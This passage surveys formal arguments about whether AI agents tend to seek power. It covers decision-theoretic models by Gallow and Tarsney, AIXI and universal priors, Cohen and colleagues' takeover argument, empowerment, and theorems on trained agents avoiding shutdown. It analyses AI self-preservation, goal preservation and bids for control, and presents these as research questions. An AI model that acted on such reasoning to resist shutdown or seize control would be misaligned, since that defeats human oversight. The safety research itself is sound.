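Results about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regions and Harris and Suo's mazes may not hold in other kinds of world. Two philosophers have since asked what an agent with unknown goals would choose in any decision with finitely many steps. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow found a few general tendencies but concluded that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. A year later, Tarsney used a similar model and concluded that the claim about power-seeking contains "at least an element of truth".

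### Utility at the end of the tree

A decision tree starts from a single node. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in an outcome, and the agent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The agent collects no rewards along the way and never returns to an earlier node, whereas in an MDP it collects a reward in every state it visits, discounts later rewards and can revisit states. Utilities in a tree also need not be sums of rewards.

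A strategy tells the agent what to do at each choice node. Together with the chances in the tree it produces a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the final outcomes. If strategy A gives outcome o the probability P_A(o), its expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o)·u(o),

and the agent follows a strategy for which this is highest.

The modeller must still decide what an outcome includes. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, two actions can lead to the same outcome, but in a grand-world decision they can't, because each outcome includes what the agent did. Gallow prefers grand worlds because a small-world model could rule out some preferences in advance. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might rather not interrupt its work to take over humanity's resources. Gallow also proves that for any action in a grand-world decision, infinitely many utility functions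 make it the uniquely best one, so predicting the agent's choice with certainty requires some information about its goals.

### Even odds between two plans

Gallow samples utilities under three main conditions. Every outcome has the same expected utility, μ. The distribution for each outcome is symmetric around μ, so a utility of μ + x is as likely as one of μ − x. The utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning some of them doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

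Any two plans with different lotteries are therefore equally likely to be the better one. Reflecting every utility around μ, so that μ + x becomes μ − x, gives utilities that are as probable as the original ones but reverse the agent's preference between the two plans. This holds however complicated the plans are. It fails for the skewed distribution used earlier, in which high rewards are common, because reflection would make low rewards common instead.

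With three or more options, even odds within each pair do not imply equal odds overall. If the utilities come from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has standard deviation

σ·√(Σ P_A(o)²).

If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ when its outcome is certain, 0.71σ for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.32σ for an even lottery over ten. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best of several, or the worst. Agents with random preferences therefore tend to choose actions that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, three actions have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

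The effect can be stronger. Suppose one of n actions spreads its probability so thinly across outcomes that its expected utility is almost exactly μ, while each of the others has a certain outcome. The first action is best only if all the certain outcomes fall below μ, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Gallow proves that no action in a grand-world decision can have a lower chance of being best. With eleven actions, this bound is 1/1,024, compared with 1/11 if all were equally likely to be best.

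### Roulette and changes of desire

Gallow also finds a tendency towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for five days, and taking one ends the game. With IID utilities, each prize is equally likely to be the best, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

This tendency can lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game ends after two shots at most. There are five possible endings, and the agent's utilities for them are independent draws from one normal distribution. Applying the formula above gives these figures:

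| Plan | Spread of expected utility | Chance of dying | Chance that the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | 1.00σ | 0% | 36% |
| Play once, then stop | 0.85σ | 17% | 33% |
| Play twice | 0.73σ | 31% | 31% |

The safe option is the most likely single plan because its outcome is certain. But two of the three plans start with a shot, so the agent has a 64% probability of playing at least once and about a 15% probability of dying. Allowing more rounds can only reduce the probability that the agent chooses the safe option. An agent can therefore favour having more choices without favouring its own survival.

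The remaining tendency Gallow describes is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It can reach three endings: a with its old desires, b with its old desires, and a with new ones. If their utilities are IID, the agent keeps its old desires in the best ending with probability 2/3. One exception Gallow describes is an agent that wants only to press the left-hand button. Pressing the right-hand button would give it a lasting desire to press the left, and pressing the left would give it the opposite desire. This agent gets more of what it wants by letting its desires change.

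Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has. Gallow avoids this objection by assuming that the agent judges the whole future, including any part after its desires change, by the desires it has when it chooses.

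### From tendencies to disempowerment

Gallow doubts that these tendencies make an agent likely to disempower or eliminate humans. A tendency, in Gallow's sense, is only a better than 1/n chance of choosing an option from a menu of n. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

It is also unclear whether these tendencies would favor removing people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to remove them depends on how they respond, which may be hard to predict. People can threaten an agent's options, but they also create occasions for choice, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. An agent that wants to keep its desires might resist being shut down for modification, but the people who would shut it down may be useful to it in other ways, depending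 on what it wants.

Thorstad adds that an agent could value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake. He reads Gallow's results as showing that harmful power-seeking does not follow without substantive assumptions about what the agents are like and what motivates them.

A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, the 2023 draft of Gallow's paper, objected that its models contain no actions like improving technology or gaining resources, and suggested a world in which such actions give the agent more control later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin with the new technology in such a world, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow did not know which of these opposing effects would be stronger.

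The commenter answered that the even-odds result compares whole plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns first steps. A particular plan that begins with "improve technology" may be no more likely to be best than a particular plan that doesn't, but most of the best plans could still begin that way. The commenter also proposed a version of the world without chance, where technology makes the agent's later changes ten times larger but not more numerous. Neither of Gallow's tendencies applies there, but the commenter still expected most agents to want the technology.

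The answer depends on the independence condition. Suppose an agent either builds a tool or doesn't, and then makes one of three changes. The three resulting worlds differ greatly if it has the tool and are nearly identical if it doesn't. If all six worlds have independent utilities, building the tool is best half the time. If the three near-identical worlds share a single utility, building it is best three quarters of the time. The commenter had suggested utilities that give similar worlds similar values, and another reader thought that real agents would strongly violate independence. Gallow responded to critics of the sampling by asking which distribution they would use instead.

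Clark tries to avoid assuming a distribution over goals by deriving an incentive from premises about an agent's persistence, and concedes that the size of the incentive remains open. But if outcomes record the agent's actions, then for any action, including giving in to human override, some utility function favours it. The premises must therefore exclude some goals, and claiming that the remaining goals are typical would again require a distribution.

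### Power as a set of lotteries

Sampling goals also lets Gallow and Tarsney avoid the question of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, which Sharadin raises in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). They need only ask which action maximises expected utility.

Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence for a property such as power, using a choice between two actions that lead to positions with different amounts of it. The property is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the one with less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions given in the first section, one of which is that all reshufflings of the utilities are equally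 likely. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney allows skewed distributions and utilities that depend on one another.

An agent has more power, on Tarsney's account, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean several things, and the results differ:

| What "more power" means | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: the agent keeps every lottery it would have had and gains others | Strict |
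| Interiority: the agent can also move a little in every direction from each of those lotteries | Absolute |
| Inclusion after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Interiority after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose a powerless agent gets each of three outcomes with probability 1/3, while a slightly more powerful agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.4, leaving the others at 0.3 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would rather have the extra power, because it can then make its favorite outcome more likely.

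Relabelled inclusion is close to the copy condition of the orbit theorem, and it likewise guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the branch containing the copy. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The lower branch therefore contains a relabelled copy of the upper one and an extra lottery. But the two branches are equally likely to be chosen, because the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely, since it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

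Gallow warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, it is useful by definition, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena without sacrificing anything. Tarsney replies that the first two results in the table are elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents will make sacrifices to gain power. Take an agent with utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 for the three outcomes in the example above. The powerless position is worth 0.5 to it and the slightly more powerful one 0.55. The agent would accept a risk of up to 1/11 of the worst outcome to get the second position, and a risk of up to 1/2 to be able to choose any outcome outright.

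Tarsney also argues that these notions of power cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so if it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power in the sense of inclusion. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money or energy might let the agent do a little better at any goal, which would give it more power in the sense of interiority, though Tarsney admits that this idealises resources considerably.

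The choice between small and grand worlds matters here. If outcomes record whether the agent was destroyed, a survivor cannot obtain the destroyed agent's lottery, so the first two relations never rank two different actions and only the relabelled ones can apply. Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney about survival comes from this difference in how outcomes are described.

### Positions that power does not rank

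Tarsney expects that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, hold between real options, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that, under the three conditions, no numerical score of power can both rank every position and predict what random agents prefer.

The proof compares two positions that give an agent different kinds of control. With ten outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine with probability 1/9 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Some distributions that meet all three conditions make almost every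 agent resemble the first of these agents, and others make almost every agent resemble the second. Any ranking of the two positions will therefore give the wrong prediction for one of these distributions.

Gallow's stricter conditions would settle this case. Ruling out the worst outcome raises expected utility by one ninth of the gap between the average and the worst. Boosting the best outcome raises it by one sixth of the gap between the best and the average. When utilities are symmetric around μ, the two gaps have the same distribution, so the agent is more likely to choose the second position. But not knowing an agent's goals doesn't imply that its best outcome tends to be as far above the average as its worst is below. An agent that finds most futures acceptable and dreads a few has a skewed utility function, and excluding such agents is a substantive assumption about goals.

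### Adding a bid for control

Tarsney thinks the results predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more than that to an expected utility maximiser. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a slight change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

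In a small example tree, an agent chooses between a quiet branch and a risky one. The three possible outcomes, A, B and C, have independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a distribution that meets both philosophers' conditions. The risky branch gives the agent complete control with probability q and otherwise leads to an even lottery over the three outcomes. The table shows how often the risky branch is best for two versions of the quiet branch.

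| Chance of gaining control (q) | Quiet branch gives A for certain | Quiet branch gives A half the time, B and C a quarter each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 52% | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 66% | 100% |

Only the tree changes between columns, while the distribution of preferences stays the same. In the middle column, about a third of agents stay on the quiet branch even when a bid for control would probably succeed, because A is already their favourite outcome. In the right-hand column, every agent takes the risky branch once q exceeds 1/4. Above that value, the quiet lottery lies in the interior of the set of lotteries the risky branch offers, so the result would be the same for any distribution that satisfies Tarsney's conditions. Removing the chance of control returns the share of agents taking the risky branch to 50%.

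The result depends on what happens when a bid fails. If failure led to a fourth outcome, such as permanent shutdown, agents that dreaded this outcome and cared little about the other three would stay on the quiet branch. The result also assumes that agents don't mind how they come to power. Tarsney grants that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, in which case no tendency could be certain. But someone who doesn't know the agent's goals has no reason to think aversion is more likely than attraction, so a majority of agents might still make the bid.

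In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite both papers and consider the strength of convergence arguments unsettled. They suggest assuming more about the conditions in which AI systems will exist, for example that people will constantly destroy and replace these systems, expropriate their labour and frustrate most of their goals. In the tree, this resembles moving from the middle column to the right-hand one, because an agent that gets less of what it wants from a quiet life has more to gain from control. Cappelen and colleagues would then estimate separately how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

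Tarsney also considers a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing it means risk and the loss of a quiet, private life. The results may predict very little in such a world. One agent's power also need not come at the expense of another's. If a group of friends would each agree to any pizza topping that one of them proposed, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves open when disempowering others is itself instrumentally convergent.

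### Weighting the trees

Neither Gallow nor Tarsney gives a probability distribution over decisions. Gallow sees a natural way to spread probability over desires but "no natural way to parameterise the space of all possible decisions". Some of Gallow's results therefore hold for every decision, and the rest hold only for the decisions Gallow describes. Tarsney's definitions likewise apply to every finite tree, but Tarsney doesn't say which trees are common and leaves readers to judge whether future agents will have a chance to gain near-absolute power.

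The weighting of trees would matter even if everyone agreed about preferences. When outcomes are certain and utilities are IID, the chance that an action leads to the best outcome equals its share of the outcomes, as in the earlier examples with final states. If a typical decision offers ten outcomes on one side and nine on the other, the larger side contains the best outcome about 53% of the time, which is hardly a useful prediction. With a hundred outcomes against one, it does so 99% of the time. A generator that gave every action a subtree of similar size would mostly produce trees with nearly even splits, whereas one that often ended a branch immediately, as death or shutdown does, would produce many with very uneven splits.

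## All computable environments weighted by simplicity

Gallow saw no natural way to spread probability over decisions, but researchers who study general learning agents have a candidate for spreading it over environments. They include every environment that a computer program could simulate and give more weight to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in 1964 for predicting sequences, and Marcus Hutter extended it to agents in 2000.

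### Program length as a weight

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The universal prior gives an environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

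Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used this prior to score agents. They began with expert definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and the sum covers all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The environment supplies the rewards as well as the observations, so a single weight covers both the dynamics and the goal. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it fails in environments far simpler than chess.

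Nobody can weight an infinite list of environments equally, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits these numbers and continues with 58. This is a reason for an agent to expect simple patterns, but it doesn't show that simple environments are more common. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

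The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which starts with the universal prior as its beliefs. It combines all the environments ν into one mixture,

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

updates the weights as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ. The agents in the earlier sections knew their worlds, whereas AIXI has to work out which one it is in. The ensemble therefore has two roles here, as the set of worlds that determines the score and as the agent's own beliefs. No program can compute either AIXI or the score, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on this measure of intelligence.

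### Four functions and no free lunch

Suppose someone is looking for a 1 in two boxes, each of which contains a 0 or a 1. There are four possibilities:

| Contents of A and B | Looks needed, starting with A | Looks needed, starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four are equally likely, each order finds a 1 on the first look half the time, so neither has an advantage. David Wolpert and William Macready proved more generally that if all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values are equally likely, all search methods that never revisit a point perform equally well on average. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) note in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that, under this assumption, hill climbing finds the maximum no faster than hill descending.

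Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint found that the exact condition is weaker. Two functions need equal weight only if each value occurs as often in one as in the other. In the example, only the two middle rows need equal weight. Suppose the first and last rows have probability 0.4 each, because constant functions are simple, and the middle rows have 0.1 each. Someone who finds a 1 in box A can then predict a 1 in box B with 80% confidence, but neither order of search is better. If the middle rows instead have probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, a search that starts with B finds a 1 immediately in 55% of cases, compared with 45% for a search that starts with A.

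Having more options is still an advantage under equal weights. If two boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, someone who may open both finds a 1 in three of the four cases, while someone who may open only one finds it in two. This is why the orbit theorems can establish a power-seeking tendency under the same weighting. But the advantage disappears when the equal weights are over whole environments. Suppose an environment assigns a reward of 0 or 1 to every possible sequence of up to ten actions, and all such assignments are equally likely. An agent that doesn't know the assignment expects a total reward of 5 over ten actions whatever it does, and it can't use past rewards to predict the next one. Hardly any of these environments contain anything like shutdown, after which actions no longer affect reward.

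Weighting by simplicity restores some of the difference between search methods. Everitt and colleagues proved that, once the search space is large enough, some methods do better than others. For example, suppose one of a million points has the value 1 and the rest have 0. A very short program can place the 1 at the first point, but at least half of the other positions take about 20 bits to specify. A search that checks points with short descriptions early will therefore find the 1 sooner on average.

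However, Everitt and colleagues also proved that even with the best possible method, the average number of looks needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere are all fairly simple, yet looking at one point gives hardly any clue to where the 1 is. The constant of proportionality may be tiny, so the practical advantage could still be large. Simplicity helps much more with prediction, where the number of mistakes on a computable sequence is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity.

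### How the reference machine can mislead an agent

Changing the reference machine changes the complexities. If a program of c bits lets one machine simulate another, switching to the first machine adds at most c bits to any complexity. In prediction, the switch causes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes. Legg and Hutter described their measure as objective, although they acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be extreme.

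Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, such as never leaving a room. It uses an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where reward is zero forever, once it deviates. The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

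Suppose that staying in the room has an expected value above ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent assigns probability 1/(1+ε) to the threat of hell, so leaving is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, and the agent stays. It never discovers its mistake, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations while it stays.

With ε = 0.01, leaving is worth at most 0.0099. The machine behind this prior needs only seven extra bits to simulate the original one. For the original machine to simulate this one, the number of extra bits is roughly what it takes to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, so a simple dogma adds few bits.

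A second example, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent that values only the rewards from its first m steps. The new machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before passing them to the environment. Every action then leads to the same distribution of rewards, so all policies are equally good.

An AIXI with a badly chosen machine can therefore score almost as low as possible on a measure that uses another machine. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, also gets nearly the highest score under some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also show that no policy has a rival that does at least as well in every environment and better in some, because for any rival there is a computable environment that punishes the rival and rewards the policy. Having this property therefore does not make AIXI special.

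These results refute the claim that the measure is objective, but they do not show that all machines are equally reasonable. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the reference machine's own complexity, for example by restricting its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but did not prove it. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could also require short translations to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and the seven-bit example suggests that only a strict limit on translation length would exclude simple dogmas.

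*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes another defence, that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. Convergence helps an observer who receives the data whatever it does, but an agent's data depend on its actions, and the dogmatic agent never leaves the room to check. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. The agent then picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. But exploration is risky when some actions are irreversible. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

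They also mention an exception for an agent that considers only ergodic MDPs, in which it keeps returning to every state whatever it does, and that looks further ahead as it ages. Its behaviour approaches the optimum whatever prior it started with, because no mistake is permanent. But these are communicating environments, where a very patient agent has the same POWER in every state. The choice of reference machine therefore stops mattering when the agent has no power to lose, but it can matter forever when some actions cannot be undone.

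### Death and takeover

The probabilities that AIXI's environments assign can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that, for an agent maximising expected reward, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward.

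If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death whenever an alternative has positive value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same agent will seek death. In an ordinary MDP, this shift would also lower the reward of the shutdown state, so the agent's behavior would not change, but here death keeps its value of 0. Self-preservation in this model therefore follows from the usual choice of reward scale, whatever weights the environments have. Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI grows more confident of its survival over time regardless of the true risk, because it only ever observes its own survival.

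In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue informally that AIXI would seek power. If a program can simulate the world, one of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If that hypothesis is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. AIXI would then find and follow a policy that lets it take over the world and control the key, if such a policy exists.

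The last step requires AIXI to predict correctly what would happen if it tried to take over. But Leike and Hutter note that AIXI is only sure to learn the value of its own policy, not of actions it never takes, so a dogmatic prior could keep it from trying. The argument also requires an environment that contains a route to takeover. Cohen and colleagues describe a variant of AIXI in a sealed room with a human operator. This agent maximizes only the rewards in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves, so by the time it can affect the outside world, it can no longer increase those rewards. They prove that the agent eventually learns this, given a further assumption about its world-models.

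Neither paper calculates how much weight the universal prior gives to environments where power-seeking is optimal. Any such figure would depend on the reference machine. If two machines can each simulate the other using ten extra bits, switching between them can change the relative weight of two groups of environments by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of avoiding shutdown could become roughly 1,000 to 1 against. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to utility functions that are separate from the environment, so the prior covers only the dynamics and the modeller must also choose a distribution over goals.

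### Empowerment

A stronger claim about universal agents involves another measure of power. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations or states. For a fixed number of steps, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′),

where A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information, or how many bits the resulting state reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing the actions. In a deterministic world, as *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains, maximising empowerment means going where the most future states are within reach. With n reachable states, empowerment is log₂ n.

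POWER averages the best attainable value over a distribution of goals, while empowerment doesn't involve goals. The table compares them for an agent that can choose one of n final states and stay in it, with uniform rewards and γ near 1.

| Final states | Empowerment | POWER, separate IID rewards | POWER, one shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 0.50 |
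| 27 | 4.75 bits | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Twenty-seven nearly identical dreams in Dreamland thus give an agent high empowerment even if no goal distinguishes between them. Measuring empowerment doesn't require choosing a distribution over goals, but the result depends even more directly on what counts as a separate state.

The action distribution that achieves the maximum in the formula also differs from the behaviour of an agent seeking empowerment, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) warn in *Empowerment*. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise calls the maximisation "a device for scoring the state".

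Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that universal agents seek power even when it brings no immediate advantage in reward. They study Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning through every possible future. Their central equation amounts to

variational empowerment = empowerment − D,

where D measures how far the agent's prediction of its own actions differs from the optimal policy, and is never negative. As the agent learns, D falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum and that the agent therefore seeks states with many options.

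The second conclusion doesn't follow. The maximum in the equation is over the approximation used to estimate empowerment, not over the states the agent could visit. When D reaches zero, the estimate equals the true empowerment of the agent's current situation, which may be low. Suppose the optimal policy is to shut down. An agent that has learned this predicts its own action perfectly, so D is zero, and it then enters a state with zero bits of empowerment.

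The derivation also uses the optimal policy as the distribution of actions, although empowerment requires the distribution that maximises the mutual information between actions and resulting states. These distributions can be very different. In a known deterministic world, a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation gives zero mutual information, because one already knows the action before seeing the resulting state.

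Hayashi and Takahashi list three idealised assumptions: the true environment has positive prior probability, computation is unlimited, and the agent can approximate empowerment. The first two help show that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but none of the three makes Self-AIXI prefer states with more options. That preference appears in their example of two regions with equal short-term reward, where an "empowerment-seeking" agent picks the one that offers more control. A designer could build such an agent by adding a bonus for empowerment. AIXI has no such bonus and would choose the region with more control only if it expected more reward there.

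## Trained agents and the tests they are given

No computer can run AIXI, and the optimal policies in the orbit theorem are nearly as impractical. Training improves a policy by trial and error, and the final policy may be far from optimal. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory to learned policies. Two theoretical papers have tried to do this, one by dropping the assumption of optimality and the other by examining which goals an agent could have after training.

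### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal agent with any procedure that turns an input θ into a choice. The input might be a reward function, but it could also be a single number. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure ends in A when its input is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

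if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

So a single rearrangement turns every input that favours A into one that favours B. The pairing argument behind the orbit theorem then applies, so at least as many inputs in every orbit favour B as favour A.

A procedure can be retargetable without maximising anything. In the Pac-Man example, let A be death and let B contain the cherry and the apple. A procedure that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility is retargetable, because swapping the utilities of death and the cherry redirects it from death to the cherry. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only on a 1 is also retargetable. Swapping the 1 for any of the other five numbers redirects it to survival, so the numbers that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by five to one. A procedure that ignores its input and always picks death is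 not retargetable.

In the same game, a player may tend to survive or to die depending on what the permutation rearranges. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure among deadly traps. At the start, the player has five possible actions. Suppose it will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to the first actions, and the player learns which of the five has the highest reward, four fifths of the arrangements of five different rewards favour an action other than the ladder, and the player dies. If rewards are assigned to the screens it can reach later, most arrangements favour the ladder, because a living player can reach more screens.

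### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli mainly ask whether a trained player leaves the first room of the game. They begin with an ideal planner that chooses which screen to see after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, because the score, the inventory and the surroundings can all differ. If there are 10,000 screens outside and 100 inside, at least 100 times as many reward functions in every orbit favour leaving as favour staying.

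Real learning algorithms cannot consider every screen. To analyze these algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli suppose the player gets a reward at the end for each key, sword, torch and amulet it holds. The deep Q-network (DQN), an influential 2015 algorithm, never leaves the first room, whatever the items are worth. Rearranging the item values cannot redirect it, so the theorem predicts no tendency to leave.

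Now suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and every item has a different positive value. If training produces a player that stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values makes the player leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has found, to be even easier to redirect.

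This result depends heavily on the assumption that the values are positive. A player that explores the extra rooms can also finish with both the key and the sword, so a player that reliably found the best inventory would leave under every arrangement of positive values. If all the values were negative, the best result would be to finish empty-handed, which the player can do without leaving, and no swap would change that, as with the StarCraft agent.

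Turner and Tadepalli call this analysis semi-formal. It relies on other researchers' findings about the algorithms, not on new training runs. The player starts in the same room during training and afterwards, so the analysis involves no new situation. It compares the players that the same algorithm would produce under different rewards.

They speculate from this that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since designers want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. In 2022 they thought training an agent was not yet dangerous, because agents could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to keep running against their designers' wishes.

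### Goals compatible with training

Training rules out many goals an agent might otherwise have had. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether agents still tend to seek power once those goals are excluded. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals, each equally likely.

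Training can leave open which goal an agent has learned. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns a state the agent has never visited, where one action leads with certainty to shutdown and the others keep it running. Krakovna and Kramar make several assumptions about this new situation:

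- The agent cannot get back from it to any state it visited in training.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent can reach at least one recurrent state, meaning a state to which some policy always returns.
- The discount rate is high enough for repeated visits to such a state to count for more than a single visit.

The proof uses the fact that training does not directly constrain rewards in unvisited states. Suppose the expected discounted number of visits to a recurrent state is greater than 1, while the agent visits shutdown only once. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be larger than that of the recurrent state. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the larger one repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. With n suitable recurrent states, there are n such swaps. Therefore, of the training-compatible goals that determine whether the agent shuts down, at least n/(n+1)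 lead it to stay on, which is at least 90% with nine recurrent states.

Giving the shutdown reward only once makes shutdown optimal much less often. On the grid, an agent that entered shutdown kept collecting the shutdown reward forever. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a self-loop state, rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. Shutdown is optimal in half of reward draws if its reward repeats forever, but in only 1 in 200 if the reward is given once, because it must then be more than 100 times the self-loop state's reward.

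The result reverses when rewards are between −1 and 0. The agent then receives a negative reward for every step it stays on, and shutdown is optimal in 199 of 200 draws. Subtracting 1 from AIXI's rewards had a similar effect.

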